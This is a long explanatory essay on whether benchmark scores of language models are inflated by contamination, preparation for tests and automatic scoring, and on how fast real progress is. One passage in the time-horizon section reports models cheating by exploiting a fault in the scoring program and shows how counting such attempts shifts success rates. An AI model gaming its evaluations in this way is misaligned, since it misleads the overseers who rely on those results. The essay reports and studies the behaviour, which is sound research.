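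Private tests keep their questions secret so that they don't leak into training data. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tests 20 models from ten providers on questions about companies' annual reports that stayed off the public web until publication. It also compares models with different training dates to check for remaining leaks. Scores on a private test are more trustworthy, but they show how much public scores are inflated only if there is a public test of the same difficulty to compare them with.

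Testing a closed model on private questions means sending them to the company's servers, so Zhang and colleagues held back some extra GSM1k problems.

### Leaked answers in open base models

Outsiders can examine an open-weight base model much more closely than a closed chatbot. A base model may keep writing after it has answered a question, so *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, let them continue past the answer, and looked for other questions from the same test in the extra text.

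ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 80.1% of GSM8K and 96.3% of HumanEval this way. The researchers counted a match only if it contained the whole question and the reference answer. On HumanEval, the model also reproduced a spelling mistake from the original. These reproductions are very direct evidence of contamination.

They then recalculated each model's scores, marking every leaked question as wrong. The averages cover 20 benchmarks.

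| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But this calculation is very harsh, because it assumes that the model would have failed every leaked question without the leak. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.2% to 17.2%, mainly because only 19.9% of the questions are left to earn points on. We can work out how well it did on those:

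17.2 / 19.9 ≈ 86%

The model got about 92% of the leaked questions right. If both groups of questions are equally hard, and the model hadn't seen the ones it didn't write out, the leak added about 5 points to its GSM8K score rather than 74. The second assumption is doubtful because a model can memorise a question without writing it out word for word in this experiment, so its 86% score on those questions may also be too high.

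The same calculation for OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, gives 97% on the unleaked questions and 99% on the leaked ones. So even when almost all of a test has leaked, the effect on the score could be anywhere from small to very large. Measuring it would require new questions of equal difficulty.

### Do developers report their scores accurately?

Inflated scores could also come from misreporting. Epoch AI checked this for GPQA Diamond by running one model from each of eight developers and comparing the scores it got with the published ones. Mistral hadn't published a score for its model, so Epoch AI used one from a third party that Mistral had endorsed.

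| Model | Published score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
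| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch AI's, but the average difference is only 0.7 points, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare. The comparison rules out gross misreporting, but with standard errors of 2 to 3 points, it would not detect an exaggeration of less than about 4 to 6 points in any single model's score. Many rival models are separated by less than that.

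The agreement doesn't show that the scores measure ability correctly. Epoch AI used the same questions as the developers, so a model that had memorised the answers, or been trained on hundreds of similar questions, would do equally well in both runs. Llama 4 Maverick passed this check although Meta had used a different version of the model on Chatbot Arena. The comparison is also limited to one benchmark and to models released by 2025.

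### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

New questions with the same scoring rule can reveal preparation for the old ones, but not whether the rule rewards the right thing. SWE-bench counts a fix as correct if it passes automatic tests, but in a real project a maintainer, the person responsible for the code, also has to accept it.

To measure how much this matters, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 problems. The fixes came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether to accept each fix or request changes, without being told who had written it.

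The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or with past decisions, so a rejection doesn't always mean a fix is bad. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers would accept a model's fixes for 34% of the problems, its adjusted score is 50%.

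The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the automatic tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. After this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24.2 points higher on the tests than from the maintainers, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points.

Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR also used a more lenient standard, counting a fix as successful if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The scores were again about half of those from the automatic tests.

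METR assumed that maintainers would reject every fix that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such fixes for 27 problems, and they found a valid fix for only one of the problems. Tests that reject good code are therefore unlikely to change the result much in this sample.

The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict reviewer may have had a large influence on those figures. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes.

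The models got one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their code after a review. On the other hand, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models because real projects often require tests. METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable code, and it thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems.

This gap differs from the one that Zhang and colleagues measured. Suppose a model's fixes pass the automatic tests for 70% of a benchmark's problems and the same kind of tests for 64% of equally hard new problems, but maintainers would accept its fixes for only 40% of the new ones. Preparation then accounts for 6 points, which a new set of problems would remove. The other 24 would remain, because they come from what the tests fail to measure.

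Contamination can make both the test scores and the maintainer acceptance rates in METR's data too high, and the gap between them too small. A model that had memorised the original human fix would pass the tests, and maintainers would probably accept its code about as often as they accept other human fixes.

### Do rankings survive better than levels?

If preparation adds 10 points to every model's score, the scores are too high but the ranking doesn't change. Two models switch ranks only if the difference between their benchmark-specific gains is larger than the gap between their public scores. On ImageNet, the drops were so similar that even leads of a few points mostly remained.

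The overstatement varies more among language models. Scores fell by between 0 and 8% from GSM8K to GSM1k, so a 3-point lead on GSM8K might not reflect greater ability, though a 15-point lead would. On the modified DeepSWE tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro stayed ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but its lead shrank from 8.0 to 5.5 points. A change of that size could reorder the top three DeepSWE scores of September 2026.

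Balunovic and colleagues found rank correlations above 80% between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC, a contest run by students at Carnegie Mellon University. This suggests that one contest is a good guide to the general order of models. An individual model's rank can still differ widely between contests. GLM 4.5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was second of 12 models on AIME 2025 but ninth on CMIMC. Z.ai may have prepared it for AIME, or it may do worse on harder problems.

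Rankings are less reliable when the new test measures something different. On math competitions that require only a final answer, Grok 4 averaged 90.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79.5%. On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where human judges graded full proofs, Grok got 5.0 of 42 points and Gemini 13.3. Grok often lost points because it gave an answer with hardly any explanation.

METR's data contain a similar reversal. METR estimated each model's time horizon, defined here as how long a person would need for a task that the model completes half the time.

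| Model | By automatic tests (minutes) | By maintainers' decisions (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 8 |

GPT-5 ranks second by the automatic tests but level with the oldest model by the maintainers' decisions, and METR found its code substantially worse in quality than the Anthropic models'. The time horizon estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are of similar length. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranks first by both measures, and its time horizon is about six times as long by the automatic tests as by the maintainers' decisions.

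A large lead on a prominent benchmark is fairly good evidence that one model is better than another at that kind of test. It is weaker evidence that the model is better at real work, and a score of 80% is poor evidence that a model can do 80% of the corresponding jobs.

### Leading developers, followers and open-weight models

The leading models' scores fell the least on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the leading developers may have been more careful about contamination, or that their models may have been good enough to solve new problems whether or not they had seen the old ones. They favoured the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only model in its family without signs of overfitting, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

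Small gaps are also to be expected on easy tests, because a model that can solve 95% of new problems can gain at most 5 points from memorising the old ones. A strong model's small gap on an easy test is therefore little evidence of a small gap on a hard one, where memorised answers could add much more. Memorisation may explain why GPT-6 Astra scored much lower on newer software flaws than on ExploitBench.

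Open-weight models have shown some of the largest gaps, including QwQ-Preview-32B on AIME 2024 and the Phi models on GSM1k. But many of them were also smaller or weaker than the closed models in the same studies, so openness may not be the reason. Openness alone doesn't lead to large leaks either, since Hy3-preview-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base lost less than 2 points when researchers marked their leaked questions wrong.

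Outsiders can also search open-weight models far more thoroughly than closed ones. Companies don't usually release the base versions of their closed models, so outsiders can't check whether those would write out GSM8K too. Researchers still found problems in some of the closed models they tested. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 MMLU questions for six older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average. The drop was 19.8 points in law and ethics, though the indirect wording may have made the questions harder to understand.

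The evidence is thinnest for the newest closed models. GSM1k dates from 2024, Epoch AI's check of GPQA Diamond and METR's reviews end with models from 2025, and the new runs in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* include no closed American model. None of these studies covers GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cautions that gaps on short questions don't establish a similar gap for work on whole software projects, where developers now compete most.

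## Does the race make progress look faster than it is?

Preparing for a benchmark can make scores far too high without making them rise too fast. The measured change in a score is the change in ability plus the change in the gain from preparation, so preparation distorts the pace only while that gain is growing or shrinking. Most studies of inflated scores compare two tests at one date, so they can show that scores are too high but not whether they are rising too fast.

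Suppose the best models' ability rises by 10 points every year. In the first year developers start preparing for the test, and the benchmark-specific gain goes from 2 points to 8. After that, further preparation adds nothing. (All these numbers are made up.)

| | Start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Benchmark-specific gain | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Score | 42 | 58 | 68 |

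The score rises by 16 points in the first year and by 10 in the second. Throughout the second year it is 8 points too high, but because that error is constant, the 10-point rise is accurate. Ability rises steadily over both years, so someone who trusted the scores would wrongly think that progress had slowed by more than a third.

Preparing for one test can add only a limited number of points, so it distorts the pace of progress less over five years than over one. But developers move to new benchmarks every year or so, and the gain from preparation probably grows fastest when a benchmark has just become prominent. An observer who always watches the newest prominent benchmark would therefore repeatedly see something like the distortion in the first year of the example.

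Early scores can also understate models' ability because the models don't yet know the test's format. Once developers teach them the format, their scores jump. The new scores may be accurate, but the rise exaggerates how much the models improved.

### Old and new models after the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this directly by dividing their 56 base models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers' technical reports began to mention practices that may amount to training on the test task. The researchers described each model's accuracy with the formula

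accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is pretraining compute, c is the threshold below which models only guess, and r is the accuracy of guessing. N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead over older models with the same pretraining compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same multiple-choice or mathematics practice before testing it again. The older models improved much more than the newer ones. Afterwards the two groups differed by about half a point on each test, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

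The result held when the researchers moved the dividing date to September 2023 or January 2024. It also held on MMLU when they gave the newer models an advantage by choosing the best training settings for them. The researchers also tested whether a program could distinguish older models from newer ones using only their scores and the amount of computing used to train them. On GSM8K, it was right 73.9% of the time. That fell to 52.5%, barely better than a coin flip, when the older models had been trained on 64,000 practice examples and the newer ones had not.

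The researchers measured progress since November 2023 as the area between two curves, one tracing the older models' best scores at each level of compute and the other tracing the best scores of all models. When all the models had equal practice, the area shrank from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K, so more than four fifths of the apparent improvement disappeared on each benchmark.

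This is progress at equal computing, but leading developers have also kept using more. Accuracy rose with computing both before and after the practice. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 5 points, and a newer model has four times the computing of an older one and a 7-point advantage from practice. The newer model scores 17 points higher, and 10 of those points remain once both models have practiced equally. The scores then overstate progress by 70%, a large distortion but much smaller than the sixfold one the researchers report for progress at equal computing.

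The lead that the newer models lost may also have been partly real. On MMLU it was probably an illusion, at least as a measure of knowledge, because it almost vanished when the researchers removed the lettered answers. GSM8K is harder to interpret. Practising 600,000 mathematics problems should teach a model some mathematics as well as the style of the test, so the older models may have caught up in a real skill. Someone who uses a newer model without training it further benefits from that skill.

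The researchers repeated the comparison on five harder tests, using the same practice material.

| Benchmark | Newer models' lead before practice (points) | After practice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MATH Level 5 (hard mathematics problems) | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 1.5 | about 0 |
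| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 1.4 | about 0 |

On MMLU-Pro and MATH Level 5, newer models kept a statistically significant lead after practice. They may really have been better at these tests, or the practice questions may have been too different from the test questions. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers per question, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers removed six wrong answers from each MMLU-Pro question, practice cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. This favours the second explanation for MMLU-Pro, although a lead of 1.6 points could still be real.

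A lack of practice can also make progress look sudden. Without practice, the older models scored no better than chance on MMLU below about 10²² operations of pretraining, and scores climbed above that point. After practice on 64,000 examples, the climb began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a tenth as many. Some of what looks like a new ability in large models may therefore be one that smaller models had but couldn't show in the test's format.

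The researchers also tested instruction and chat models. Before practice, the newer ones led the older ones by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K; afterwards, they led by at most 0.1 and 2.7 points. The largest model in the experiment had 70 billion parameters, the newest dated from June 2024, and none was closed. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much preparation contributed to the progress of the closed models of 2025 and 2026, which developers train much more heavily with reinforcement learning.

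### What later models show

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, examined the effect of release date in a much larger collection of open-weight models. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and ran more than 2,000 of their own, on models released up to March 2026. Most of these models had received further training after pretraining.

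For each benchmark, the researchers estimated a curve showing the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If 60 of 1,000 new models score above the old curve, rather than the expected 20 or so, the best attainable score for a given amount of compute has risen.

Between mid-2024 and March 2025, the curves for MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH and MuSR hardly moved. The share of new models on or below the old curve stayed within 2 points of 98%. That range is looser than it sounds, because at 96%, twice as many models as expected would be above the curve. Still, if scores at equal computing hardly rose, benchmark-specific gains can't have grown much, unless real ability fell at the same time.

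By contrast, scores on MATH Level 5, a mathematics test, kept rising even when the amount of computing stayed the same. Models that had only been pretrained scored far below the curve on this test, but close to it on knowledge tests such as MMLU-Pro. The later stages of training therefore matter much more for mathematics, and they are also where developers can most easily train a model for a particular test.

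Zhang, Jin and colleagues also checked whether contamination had inflated leading models' scores on AIME 2025 and found no clear evidence that it had. That makes memorised answers a less likely explanation for the rise in those scores, but developers could still have trained their models on thousands of similar problems.

In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave mathematics models equal practice without a separate set of training problems. Each model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then answers each benchmark question many times and receives a reward for every answer that matches its most common one. If 9 of its 16 answers to a question are 12, the training reinforces those nine, even if 12 is wrong.

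The researchers applied this method to Qwen2.5-Math, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and to versions that others had trained further to reason about mathematics. According to the original papers, the further-trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter model outperformed it by about 27 points on average. After equal practice, the lead almost disappeared, and the original model beat several of them. A plot of the published results by date would therefore have shown a good deal of progress that disappears after equal practice.

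One exception was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers and kept its lead. Equal practice therefore doesn't make all models score the same, and some of the reported progress was real.

To check whether practising on a benchmark's own questions amounts to cheating, even without the answer key, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of the questions and tested them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal. A more serious objection is that reinforcement learning may improve a model's reasoning, in which case the original model caught up by gaining the same ability as its rivals. The models were also small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters.

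The same method also showed that some scores were too low. On a benchmark of hospital cases, base models did badly at first, but after practice they were about as accurate as doctors. If a developer trained a model on this benchmark's format, the published score would rise steeply, even though the model already had much of the ability behind it.

### Which tests people watch

The choice of tests can exaggerate progress even if no developer prepares for any of them. Esposito and Zhang point out that a question distinguishes best between models when its difficulty is close to what the leading models can manage. A test whose questions are all too hard or too easy hardly responds to an improvement. We can see the effect with the logistic function σ, if a model's score is σ(ability − difficulty) and ability rises by 2 units every year:

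| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus difficulty | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Score (%) | 2 | 12 | 50 | 88 | 98 |
| Rise in the past year (points) | – | 10 | 38 | 38 | 10 |

Scores on the test rise by an average of 24 points a year, but people are most likely to talk about it in the second and third years, when scores rise by 38 points a year. If they then switch to a harder test that models are just beginning to solve, they will see another 38 points a year. Companies also have a reason to switch, since a steep rise makes a better announcement than a flat line. The rapid rises on ARC-AGI and FrontierMath partly reflect this selection, because tests on which scores rose more slowly got less attention.

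In the last year in the table, the score understates progress, because ability rises as fast as before but the score has only 12 points left to gain. Faulty questions also lower the highest score a model can reach. If 40% of a test's problems are impossible to answer correctly and a model goes from solving half of the sound ones to solving 80%, its score rises by only 18 points, from 30% to 48%.

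Retiring solved tests can hide progress too. Suppose the average score on prominent benchmarks is 50% this year, and developers then replace the easiest benchmarks with harder ones. Next year's average may again be 50%, even though the models are much better. This affects only people who average whatever tests are current, which is roughly what readers do when they compare one year's announcements with the next year's.

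Differences in testing can make progress look faster or slower than it is. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that its new Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured an average of 55% in 16 runs and attributed the gap to different settings. A chart that took an older model's score from Epoch AI and the new model's score from Anthropic would show 10 extra points of progress that may be due to the settings, while a chart that swapped the sources would hide 10 points.

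Formatting can have a similar effect. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat, an early open-weight model, scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where random guessing gives 25%. The model often received no points for a question because it didn't write its answer in the required form. A later model with no more knowledge that always named a letter would score about 10 points higher.

### A single index from many tests

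An index that combines many benchmarks is less sensitive to the history of any one of them. Epoch AI initially built the Epoch Capabilities Index from nearly 40 benchmarks to track trends over longer periods than a single test can cover. The index now combines 59 benchmarks and scores 264 models.

The statistical model behind the index gives every AI model an ability, and every benchmark a difficulty and a steepness:

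expected score = σ(steepness × (ability − difficulty))

A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. It can compare two models that haven't taken the same test, as long as other models' scores connect their tests. If an older model took tests A and B and a newer one took B and C, their scores on B show how far apart the models are, and the fit can then place A and C on the same scale. The index can therefore keep rising after a test is saturated, because harder tests can still measure improvement.

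Epoch AI also corrects for guessing and for known errors. On a test with four answer choices per question, a score of 70% becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25) = 60%, so pure guessing counts as zero. The first version of FrontierMath Tier 4 had faults in 40% of its problems, so a score of 30% on that version becomes 30/60 = 50%. These corrections remove part of the distortion caused by low score ceilings and faulty questions.

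Combining tests also reduces the effect of preparing for any one of them. If the index were a plain average of 59 scores, a developer that gained 10 points on one test through preparation would raise its average by less than 0.2 points. But many models lack scores on most of the tests, and Epoch AI requires only four. With four scores, the same 10-point gain would raise the average by 2.5 points. A new model's first scores are also likely to come from the prominent tests in its announcement, which are the ones its developer had most reason to prepare for.

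The index does not protect against inflated scores if all developers prepare for the whole set of benchmarks. Every score then rises as it would if ability had risen, and the increase appears in the index as a gain in ability. Many of the benchmarks also appear in the companies' own tables, including GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified, DeepSWE, OSWorld 2.0 and ExploitBench. The set also contains less common tests, such as chess puzzles and mystery games, which developers have less reason to train for.

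Epoch AI uses each model's best score across settings, such as levels of reasoning effort, which may also favour newer models. If a model had six equally good settings, and each score had a standard error of 2 points, the best of the six would be about 2.5 points too high on average. An older model with one setting would not have its score inflated in this way. The effect on the index should be small, since more reasoning usually improves performance, but it exaggerates the pace of progress if newer models tend to have more settings.

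There is some evidence that preparation affects the relationship between tests. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 open-weight models on 24 benchmarks. In ordinary testing, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, and after every model had received the same practice for each benchmark, about 88% of the time. (These percentages correspond to rank correlations of 0.52 and 0.76.)

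After practice, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. This supports describing general ability with one number. But developers' scores come from ordinary testing, where other factors matter more, and some of these may reflect which tests a developer trained for. The models in the study had at most 14 billion parameters, and the newest were from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families.

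Epoch AI estimates that the best index value rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, though it warns that values from before 2023 are very uncertain. In a separate calculation, the rise was 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year.

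Progress continued at about the same rate over the following two years. OpenAI's o1-mini had 137 points in September 2024, so an increase of 14 points a year would have brought the best model to about 165 by September 2026. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra 167. The index is much less precise over shorter periods. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138 points, and those 5 points equal more than four months of progress at the current rate.

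The timing of the acceleration doesn't settle whether it is real. Epoch AI connects it with reasoning models and with developers' greater use of reinforcement learning, in which models practise thousands of tasks that a program can check. Most benchmarks are also checked by a program. The acceleration is real if this training makes models better in general, but the index would show the same acceleration if the training mainly makes them better at tasks with automatic checks.

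### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It has no maximum in principle, although any set of tasks has a longest one. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of the time horizon to look for accelerations, because steady doubling then appears as a straight line.

In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. At the faster rate, the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, and at the slower rate about 3.6-fold. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, or about 128 days, for the length of task that models complete 80% of the time.

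Two estimates show that progress sped up, but the estimated size of the acceleration depends on the method. A fall in the doubling time from 196 to 89 days means the pace more than doubled, and the 196-day figure would be even higher if it excluded the recent models. Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the same measure and found an acceleration of only 40%, starting in October 2024.

If an error multiplies every model's time horizon by the same number, such as two, the doubling time is still correct. Even an error that affects only recent models may matter less than it seems. In March 2026, METR corrected its calculations and cut recent values by up to 20%, which is about a month of progress at a doubling time of 89 days.

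The newest models are harder to measure. METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and in spring 2026 it could say only that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. This measure therefore doesn't show whether progress sped up, slowed down or kept the same pace after that.

Models can also cheat, for example by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 has three values, depending on how it counts such attempts, and METR doesn't regard them as robust. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeds honestly in 45, cheats in 20 and fails in 35. Its success rate is 45% if cheating counts as failure, 65% if it counts as success, and 56% if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. The 50% time horizon is shorter than these tasks by the first rule and longer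 by the other two. If newer models cheat more often, counting cheating as success also exaggerates the pace of progress.

The time horizon is one of the 59 inputs to Epoch AI's index, so it doesn't independently confirm the index. Its weight is small, so the two measures could still disagree. But both depend largely on automatically scored tasks, so both would miss any ability that such scoring doesn't capture.

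### Progress when preparation helps less

METR's study of software maintainers allows a rough comparison of the pace of progress as measured by automatic tests and by maintainers' decisions. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 50 (3.6 doublings) by the automatic tests, and from 2 minutes to 8 (two doublings) by the maintainers' decisions. Progress therefore looked almost twice as fast by the automatic tests.

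Rounding can't explain this difference, because the maintainers' figures give at most 2.5 doublings and the automatic tests give at least 3.5. The estimates are rough, though, and GPT-5 would make the difference look much bigger, since by the maintainers' decisions it was no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Something other than preparation could also explain the gap. As models get better at making code work, style and fit with the project may become the main reasons for rejection, and models may improve more slowly on these.

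Other comparisons suggest the opposite. Models scored lower on the replication of ImageNet than on the original test, but a 10-point lead on the original grew to about 11 points on the replication, so the original slightly understated progress. Those models were from an older generation of AI systems, however.

The leading models lost the least accuracy on the replication of GSM8K. Suppose a developer's weaker model scores 60% on the old test and 54% on the new one, and its next model scores 90% on both. The developer has then gained 30 points on the old test but 36 on the new one. Progress on a public test can look too slow when a developer replaces an overfitted model with a better, less overfitted one.

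Results on Witness, the private benchmark of puzzle games, suggest that ARC-AGI-3 overstated the improvement from Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, although the two benchmarks may be sensitive to different improvements.

These comparisons give mixed results. Preparation seems to exaggerate progress most when a format is new to developers, and less once models can solve new problems of the same kind. The maintainers' reviews also suggest that automatic scoring can exaggerate progress even when contamination isn't the cause.

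### How much of the pace is real?

Several observations support the view that the race makes progress look much faster than it is. Developers buy practice environments that resemble prominent benchmarks, and their greater use of reinforcement learning coincides with the acceleration in the index. When researchers gave older open-weight models similar practice, most of the newer models' lead at equal compute disappeared. Maintainers' judgments of code showed much slower progress than automatic test scores did. Most of the broad measures consist of tasks that suit this training, so they could all rise without a comparable improvement in ordinary work.

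This account doesn't easily explain why the increase is so large and has lasted so long. Preparation would have to add more every year, including on newly published tests, to produce a steady rise of 14 points a year in the index. The account also doesn't easily explain why models went from about 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems are difficult for professional mathematicians. Practice on similar problems may have helped a great deal, but a model that can solve such problems after practice has learned a lot of mathematics.

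One view is that models are improving about as fast as their scores suggest, even if the scores are often a few points too high. Scores have risen on very different kinds of tests, from mathematics to computer use, and many of the problems were new to the models. Developers have used more computing power, which raises accuracy even after every model has had the same practice. Much of the preparation for benchmarks also teaches useful skills. One model that practised in command-line environments, for example, got better at business and service tasks too. Tests with faulty questions or little room for higher scores may even hide some of the improvement.

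Some evidence is hard to explain if rising benchmark scores reflect only real improvement. GPT-5 scored well on automatic tests but did no better than a 2024 model when maintainers reviewed its work. Models' rankings on different tests also agree much better after the models have had equal practice, and Kimi K3.1 Pro lost 15.8 points when researchers made small changes to coding tasks. Those changes may have made the tasks harder, which could explain part of the drop, and inconsistent reviewing could explain part of GPT-5's result.

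The evidence is consistent with rapid, real progress that competition exaggerates more on some tests than on others. The exaggeration is probably largest on a newly prominent benchmark and smallest when progress is measured over several years and many tests. It could account for most of one model's lead over its predecessor on a single benchmark, but it is unlikely to account for most of the improvement since 2023.

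The acceleration since 2024 is less certain than the improvement. If real ability rose by 8 index points a year throughout, and preparation added 7 points a year from April 2024, the index would have shown the same acceleration, from 8 to 15 points a year. That would require preparation to have added about 17 points by September 2026, more than the difference between o1-mini and GPT-5, whose score Epoch AI put at 150. A distortion that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the acceleration. We can't tell how much from the equal-practice experiments, because the older ones end just as the acceleration begins and the newer ones use small open-weight models.

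## Does the race help or harm research, and what would reduce the harm?

A benchmark can be useful to researchers even if its scores are wrong, because someone choosing between two methods only needs to know which is better. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt builds on this idea to defend benchmark competition in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay that announces his book on the subject and was published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

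### The case that competition drives progress

Hardt concedes most of the critics' points, agreeing that developers overfit to tests, that scores give a distorted picture of what models can do, and that benchmarks favour large technology companies. But he thinks the critics haven't explained why the field advanced quickly despite reusing its test sets. According to statistical theory, researchers should lock a test set away, because it loses its value once they use the results to improve their models. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet. More than 15,000 papers report results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes such as frogs and trucks, and by that theory those results should have become nearly worthless.

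Hardt attributes this to the rankings, which stayed reliable although the scores did not. Models rank in much the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and their order on ImageNet carries over to many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset that matches ImageNet in size but otherwise differs from it as much as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

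ImageNot supports Hardt's claim more directly than the replication by Recht and colleagues does. They tested already trained models on new photos, and such a model may do well because of its training data. ImageNot retrained every design on the same new data, so the winner is probably a better method.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) adds an example from outside computer science. It describes the 2024 Nobel Prize awarded to John Jumper and Demis Hassabis, who used AI to predict protein structures, as the first for benchmark-driven research.

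The argument is weaker for today's race between companies. Benjamin Recht, a co-author of the ImageNet replication, writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that machine learning researchers persuade one another by sharing data and code. This sharing lets others learn the method behind a winning result. Companies now announce many records without publishing the training data or the full method, so rivals learn that a score is possible but not how to reach it. Hardt himself points out that nobody outside a company knows what its language models have trained on, and that a worse model may rank higher because it "crammed better for the test".

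### The case that it narrows research

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object to treating a few influential tests as measures of general ability. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, including one of carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark of "language understanding" likewise covers less than its name implies, because any finite set of tasks is specific to its data and scoring rule. They don't deny that such tests are useful.

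A 2021 study by Koch and colleagues found that most research communities had concentrated on fewer and fewer datasets over time, and that a handful of elite institutions had introduced the dominant ones. Eriksson and colleagues review this study and also cite a count of 3,765 benchmarks, only a small minority of which came into wide use. The pattern was roughly the same in 2025, when developers shared a core of perhaps 15 or 20 benchmarks and reported many others that hardly anyone else used.

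Concentration can also affect which methods survive. In a later work, Koch and Peterson argue that researchers who need a record score to publish in a leading journal or conference are safest making small improvements to a proven method. They note that several older approaches, such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks, faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. Deep learning suits benchmarks because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing.

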